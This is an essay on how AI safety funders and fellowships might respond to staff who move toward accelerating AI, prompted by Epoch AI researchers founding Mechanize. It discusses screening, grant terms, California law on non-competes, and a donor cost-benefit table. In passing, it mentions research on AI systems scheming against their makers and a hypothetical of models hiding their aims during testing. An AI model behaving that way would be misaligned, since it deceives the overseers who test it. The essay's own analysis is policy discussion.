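During the quarrel over Mechanize, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described Epoch's funding as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped. Donors wanted data and forecasts, and Epoch supplied them. On this view, Mechanize's founders owed their funders good research while at Epoch, but nothing after they left. Barnett has called a permanent duty to past funders absurd. A critic replied that society often expects people to wait before working for the other side, but doubted that the founders had broken any such rule.

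The argument works best for grants that buy a particular product. But Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists most of Coefficient Giving's money as general support, which a nonprofit can spend as it thinks best. A donor who gives general support relies on the judgement of the people in charge, so it matters more if their aims change. This concern hardly applies to Barnett, who did not run Epoch and had argued publicly against a pause since 2023. A funder worried by his views could have asked about them. The concern applies more to Besiroglu and Sevilla, who helped decide what Epoch worked on.

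### Asking applicants what they want

If the field has recruited people who never shared its worries, funders and employers could address this by asking applicants how soon they would like AGI to arrive and whether they might use what they learn to start an AI company. After Mechanize launched, one critic wrote that forecasting groups needed to be more careful about whom they hired.

An Epoch employee replied that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble", and that AI safety would suffer if it relied only on forecasts by committed safety advocates. The critic answered that applicants were free to say they might use what they learned to start an AI company, but that nobody had to hire them. The critic added that people should read good forecasts whatever the forecaster believes, and that the only question was whom safety donors should pay. But these donors pay for much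 of the forecasting, so the people they refuse to fund may never produce a forecast. An employer that hired only people who feared AGI soon would have turned away Erdil, for example, who expected AGI decades later than most of his readers did. His arguments about computing power and routine work gave those readers something to test their own views against.

The AI safety field is already close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and partners, and who find it easier to hire people they know. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. The article quotes a group of researchers who warn that people worried about AI may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour. If employers screened for worry about AI, researchers would have fewer colleagues likely to catch such mistakes.

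MATS, the fellowship for aspiring safety researchers, has considered screening applicants more strictly. In an internal memo, Chris Ackerman argued for filtering fellows more aggressively on their commitment to safety, according to MATS. The programme's May 2026 review recommended keeping the question that asks applicants to rank AI risks as a quick screen, but not trusting the answers blindly. It also suggested asking what applicants had built, published or contributed instead of counting the safety courses they had taken. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references, and the review proposed pointing them out to the people who choose fellows. That might help to identify committed applicants, but it would also favour those who already know people in the field.

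Programmes can ask about motives without using much staff time if they save the questions for finalists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from the field's fellowships in 2026, and reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If 3% were typical, the fellowships would receive roughly 75,000 applications a year, and spending ten minutes on each applicant's motives would take 12,500 hours. Spending an hour with each successful finalist would take at most 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year.

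Turning away good people by mistake could cost more. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, somebody from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought that a figure of ten was also plausible. Suppose that 80 of a programme's fellows would go into safety and 10 into capabilities. A screen keeps out 5 of the 10, but also rejects 2 of the 80. Even on the lower figure, the loss outweighs the gain:

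2 safety researchers × 10 = 20 capabilities researchers, against 5 kept out

People who run training programmes have an interest in believing such ratios. This example exaggerates the loss, because the programme would give the empty places to other applicants. A company founder may also speed up AI much more than an ordinary engineer. The screen would be worth having if one of the five people it kept out would have had the effect of fifty engineers, but no programme knows how to identify that person.

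A programme that rejects applicants for wanting AI sooner will mostly teach them to hide that view, and will then know less about its fellows. Some critics would rather let organisations hire people with any view and take more care over promotions. That would not have helped at Epoch, where Besiroglu was associate director from the start, but the idea is sound. A junior researcher who favours faster AI can do little harm by cleaning a dataset, whereas a director chooses which datasets and tests exist. Funders could therefore question only the people who will set priorities. Employers in California should not tell staff what to say in public. State law bars them from controlling employees' political activity, a term courts have read broadly, so a rule against arguing for faster AI could be unlawful.

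### When a grantee's views change

Questions at the hiring stage do not help if people change their minds later. Sevilla says that he became sceptical of AI risk after helping to start Epoch, so he might have passed any test in 2022. He might also be right, so if a grantee who studies AI concludes that the danger is smaller than the funder thinks, the funder should find out why before treating this as a problem with the grantee.

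A funder could pay Sevilla to write up which findings changed his mind, and pay a critic to respond. This would cost a few weeks' salary, which is little for a good argument about whether the funder's other grants are based on a mistake. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving already wants to support something similar. Her essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, invites proposals for events like The Curve, a conference for people from different camps in the AI debate.

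Funders could also ask the leaders of each organisation once a year whether their views on AI have changed in ways donors would want to know about. This would take about an hour. It might have warned Epoch's donors before April 2025, though those who followed Sevilla closely already had some notice, because he had posted in January that slowing AI down was a mistake. Leaders will stop answering honestly if they lose grants for it. A funder could reduce this risk by promising that a change of opinion will not end a grant that has already begun.

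It is harder to say whether donors can ask for their money back. In the argument about Mechanize, one commenter pointed out that Epoch had raised money in early 2023 for work up to September 2025, so it may have been spending donations made before Sevilla changed his mind. The commenter compared this to a left-wing campaign group that becomes moderate, and said such a group should not spend its old supporters' money on its new cause. But the commenter thought Epoch had changed less than that, and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, should then repay its donors because it had shifted its focus to AI.

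Epoch's donors seem to have a weak claim, because although Sevilla's opinion changed, Epoch kept publishing data about AI, as it had promised. The claim would be much stronger if Epoch had stopped its public work and begun making private training tasks for labs. In America, a donor who gave a charity money without conditions generally cannot take it back just because its leaders changed their minds. A funder that wants the right to do so should write it into the grant agreement. The agreement should base that right on changes in the organisation's work, which both sides can check, rather than on its leaders' opinions.

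Paying in instalments would also limit how much money is at stake. Suppose a funder gives $6 million for two years of work, the organisation spends it evenly, and it changes course after nine months. It would have $3.75 million left if the funder had paid everything at the start, but only $750,000 if the funder paid every six months. However, people who work from one payment to the next find it hard to plan. After FTX collapsed in 2022, many in effective altruism argued that nonprofits needed larger reserves and that short grants gave funders too much power. A funder could address part of this objection by promising to make each payment unless the organisation's work has changed.

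### Pay, shares and cooling-off periods

If people leave for money, nonprofits could pay them more. Raising the salaries of twenty researchers from $150,000 to Mechanize's early offer of $500,000 would cost $7 million a year, close to the $8.5 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in April 2025. The higher salaries would still not match the shares that AI companies give their staff, and they would attract some applicants who cared only about the money. Barnett held his opinions before he had a financial reason to, so a pay rise might have kept him at Epoch without changing what he argued there.

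Funders could reward people for turning down chances to speed up AI. Kulveit, whose research group kept several ideas for improving language models to itself, wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thinks fixing the incentives is better than relying on people to sacrifice themselves. A funder could, for example, let researchers deposit a dated description of an idea with a trusted reviewer, and pay them if somebody else later publishes it and it works. The reviewer would have to reject vague ideas, because researchers might otherwise deposit hundreds of them. A commenter on Bergal's essay proposed insurance for people who leave a job to build up the safety field. It would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and cannot find decent work. Each policy could cost as much as $300,000, but the commenter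 expected most people to find a job within months.

Disclosing funding is easier. After the FrontierMath episode, Sevilla promised in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch would tell everyone who contributes to a benchmark who is funding it, and would name the funders when it released the benchmark. Epoch would also keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing them or by selling access to any company that wants it. If former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price", but it did not commit to charging them.

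Rules about ownership are probably the easiest of these to enforce. American employers normally own what their staff write as part of their jobs, and a funder can require a grantee to publish a benchmark or to ask permission before selling it. But ownership rules can't cover a former employee's skill at designing tests, which was probably worth more to Mechanize than any file from Epoch.

A nonprofit could also ask its staff to declare their shares in AI companies, or forbid them to hold shares in companies whose models they test. A ban would make it harder to recruit from the labs, where most people own shares, so disclosure seems the better choice. The nonprofit's own savings raise the same concern. Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in AI and chip companies so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters most. The hedge is sensible and Epoch discloses it, but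 it gives a neutral observer a small financial interest in the growth it measures.

Cooling-off periods would bar researchers from joining or founding an AI company for some months after leaving a nonprofit. In California, where Mechanize and most of the leading labs are based, an employer could not enforce one. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade or profession, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, state law has also made such contracts unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. Withholding money from researchers who broke the agreement would probably fail too. In 1965 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that ended a retired employee's pension when he went to work for a competitor.

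Employers have more power over current staff than over former staff. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing Mechanize. A nonprofit can lawfully require staff to report outside ventures, and can keep anyone who is starting a company away from confidential data and discussions with customers. A promise by the nonprofit itself would be easier to enforce than a promise by its staff. If it agreed with its funder not to sell a benchmark to AI companies for a year, a California court would consider whether that restriction was reasonable, under a 2020 ruling on agreements between businesses.

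Some people want a moral rule where no legal one exists. They argue that researchers should be able to talk to forecasters as freely as patients talk to doctors, without worrying that a forecaster will use the conversation to build a company. A defender of Mechanize's founders asked whether people who leave OpenAI over safety fears should use what they learned there only in ways OpenAI would approve of. A rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer dislikes would have silenced Kokotajlo, while a rule limited to confidential information would not have stopped Mechanize, since nobody has shown that its founders misused any.

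### Tests that labs could train on

Researchers who build evaluations learn how to build training tasks, so a funder could review evaluation projects before anyone releases them. Coefficient Giving has known about the problem for years. Before 2025, it presented two of its calls for proposals, with grants of $300,000 to $3 million, according to *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. One call was for tests of AI agents. The funder wanted these to be cheap to run and graded objectively, with the hardest tasks taking human experts several hours or more, and a lab would want much the same from a training task.

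The presentation ruled out projects to build more capable agents, and suggested that grantees could sometimes reduce the risk by keeping a benchmark private. The presenter personally thought most benchmarks do more good than harm, because they help people agree on what AI can do and govern it better. Coefficient Giving has since argued that governments need reliable evaluations and that the existing ones are not good enough for what people expect them to do. So it has good reasons to fund tests that could also speed up AI.

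A reviewer would need to know how many tasks a project contains, whether a program can grade them, and whether anyone could use the same code to produce thousands more. Fifty difficult problems are useful for measuring a model but provide little training. Software that generates and grades endless office tasks is close to what Mechanize sells. A grantee building such software could publish models' scores and keep the software private. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the scores, and scores delayed by several months could be useless to a government that was writing rules. Epoch's promise of equal access is fairer than giving one company a head start, but it also makes each test available to more labs.

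Funders could also help people build careers away from the AI companies. Habryka suggests asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building stronger AI or gaining power, or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. MATS does some of both. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from Redwood and the AI Futures Project. A funder could pay for more placements with governments, universities and independent groups, though fellows there would often have less computing power and less access to the newest models.

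Job boards can be selective too. In 2024, after a run of bad news about OpenAI, the head of the 80,000 Hours job board said it now listed only information security and direct safety jobs at the company. This limits which jobs the charity promotes without asking about anyone's opinions. But it would not have affected the four acceleration advocates from Epoch, who were not working at an AI company when they came to favour faster AI. Bergal also doubts that training programmes still speed up AI much, because AI now attracts so many other people and so much other money.

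### Teaching people to doubt "someone else will"

If people help speed up AI because they think AGI is coming anyway, training programmes could teach them what that excuse leaves out. An afternoon would be enough to work out how much difference one person makes when someone else would have done the same work, and to discuss technologies that governments have slowed. The class should also cover failed attempts to slow technologies, because otherwise it would be propaganda and the better fellows would notice. It would probably not have stopped Mechanize, whose founders seem to have wanted faster AI before they wrote that it was inevitable.

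Ngo goes further in *What just happened?*, advising people to act as though they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, because colleagues copy one another and often reason in the same way. He compares people who speed up AI for safety's sake to investors who know that the stock market is in a bubble but plan to sell just before it bursts. Each may be right about their own case, but together they make the bubble bigger. Ngo accepts that people who follow his rule will sometimes pass up a chance to do good, but thinks this is justified because others will find them easier to trust.

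He also wants people to say publicly which beliefs a major decision depends on, and to admit it later if they change their minds or those beliefs turn out to be false. He prefers statements by individuals, because when a group makes one, no member has to answer for it. A funder could ask applicants what would make them want AI to go faster and what would make them want it to go slower. Specific answers would be most useful. For example, an applicant might write that they would oppose faster AI if two leading labs reported models that hid their aims during testing. Three years later, anyone could check whether that had happened and ask what the applicant had done about it.

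People can avoid this by writing something vague, and only embarrassment would hold them to a clear answer. Kulveit's point that incentives reshape beliefs is a more serious objection, because people might sincerely explain why their old test no longer applied. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to influence leaders, because a few good examples would make it easier for everyone else. Another participant described a habit of becoming suspicious whenever a choice promised more status, and thought it could be taught in principle but that most people had to learn it through hard experience.

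### What funders and programmes have done since April 2025

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have commented publicly on Mechanize, but it has kept funding Epoch. Epoch AI says Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched. In 2026 Coefficient Giving added $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and, in October, $22.7 million. These three grants total about $26 million, nearly twice the $13.3 million it gave Epoch between June 2022 and March 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety, gave Epoch another $646,000 in 2026. So far Mechanize has not made it harder for Epoch to raise money, although one critic predicted it would. Coefficient Giving may have attached new conditions to its grants, but neither organisation has announced any.

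In her 2026 essay, Bergal accepts that programmes like those she funds can do harm, including by "empowering individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse", but she thinks the good outweighs it. Her example of the harm is Sam Bankman-Fried, and she does not mention Mechanize. Her team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per staff member, which leaves little time to study the motives of everyone who benefits.

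Responding to Epoch's critics in June 2025, Sevilla wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator", but that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to leave and start different things. According to Epoch, three other employees left with Besiroglu to create Mechanize. Sevilla also mentioned that Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their makers. Epoch said it was excited to employ people who disagree about AI for as long as their work served its mission, and it did not promise to screen new staff for their views.

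MATS has grown to three fellowships a year, and in autumn 2026 it opened a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. MATS says it also asks residency applicants to explain how their proposed work would reduce the risk. Support for founders had been growing elsewhere too. *AI safety undervalues founders*, from November 2025, argued that funders discourage ambitious people by holding back new organisations. Many critics drew nearly the opposite lesson from Mechanize, and founders' aims will matter more if the field trains more of them.

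In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change so that its job board could concentrate on AI. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) gives the speed of recent AI progress as the reason. This change will probably send more people into the field, but it does not address what they do later. Apart from Epoch, none of these organisations seems to have described its changes as a response to Mechanize. No major funder or training programme appears to have announced a cooling-off period, a limit on shares or a rule about unspent money since Mechanize launched.

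### Should a funder pay for neutral forecasts?

Suppose a donor who worries about AI is deciding whether to support a forecasting group like Epoch, which takes no side. Governments use its work to prepare for AGI, and labs and investors use it to plan. Epoch's clients have included the EU's AI Office, the British government, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the investment firm Sequoia. Its donors are also varied, and include Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark.

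The donor needs to compare the help with the harm, and can measure both in days of preparation before AGI. A forecast that helps governments prepare counts as extra days, and anything that brings AGI forward subtracts days. The values in this table are invented.

| What the donor must estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| What the forecasts are worth to people trying to make AI safe | 5 days |
| Share of that value that nobody else would supply | 60% |
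| How much sooner AGI comes because labs and investors use the forecasts | 3 days |
| Share of that speed-up that would not happen otherwise | 20% |
| Chance that the grant leads to a new company that speeds up AI | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI comes because of that company, allowing for rivals | 7 days |
| What the same money would achieve if spent on safety research | 1 day |

The net value of the grant is:

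(5 × 60%) − (3 × 20%) − (10% × 7) = 3 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 1.7 days

That is better than the single day from safety research, so the donor should fund the forecasters. The two options would be equal if the chance of producing a company like Mechanize were 20%, and above that the donor should fund safety research. But staff can also leave to start safety organisations, as Hobbhahn did. A 10% chance of producing one worth seven days would cancel out the risk from the company.

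The result depends most on what the forecasts are worth to people trying to make AI safe. If they were worth three days instead of five, the grant would be worth only half a day and the donor should refuse it. Nobody seems to have measured this for Epoch. The donor could ask officials and safety researchers which decisions they would have made differently without Epoch's data. Citations and downloads are easier to count, but they also include people who used the data to order more chips.

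A donor who wants AI sooner would instead count the speed-up from the labs and from the new company as benefits. If the extra preparation was still worth having, the grant would be worth 4.3 days to that donor. Neutral forecasters should therefore find it easier to raise money from people who welcome AI than from people who fear it. A worried donor could pay only part of the bill and leave the rest to people who want AI sooner, though the forecasters would then depend more on those people.

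Funders can use the same numbers to test a remedy. Suppose the group hires only people who worry about AI, which halves the chance of a new company and saves 0.35 days. If its forecasts become 15% less useful because everyone thinks alike, it loses 0.45 days, so the screening does more harm than good. If the chance of a new company had been 20% to begin with, the screening would save 0.7 days and be worth doing. A clause that stopped the new company from using the group's benchmarks might reduce the company's effect by only a tenth, saving 0.07 days, but it would hardly hinder the forecasters.
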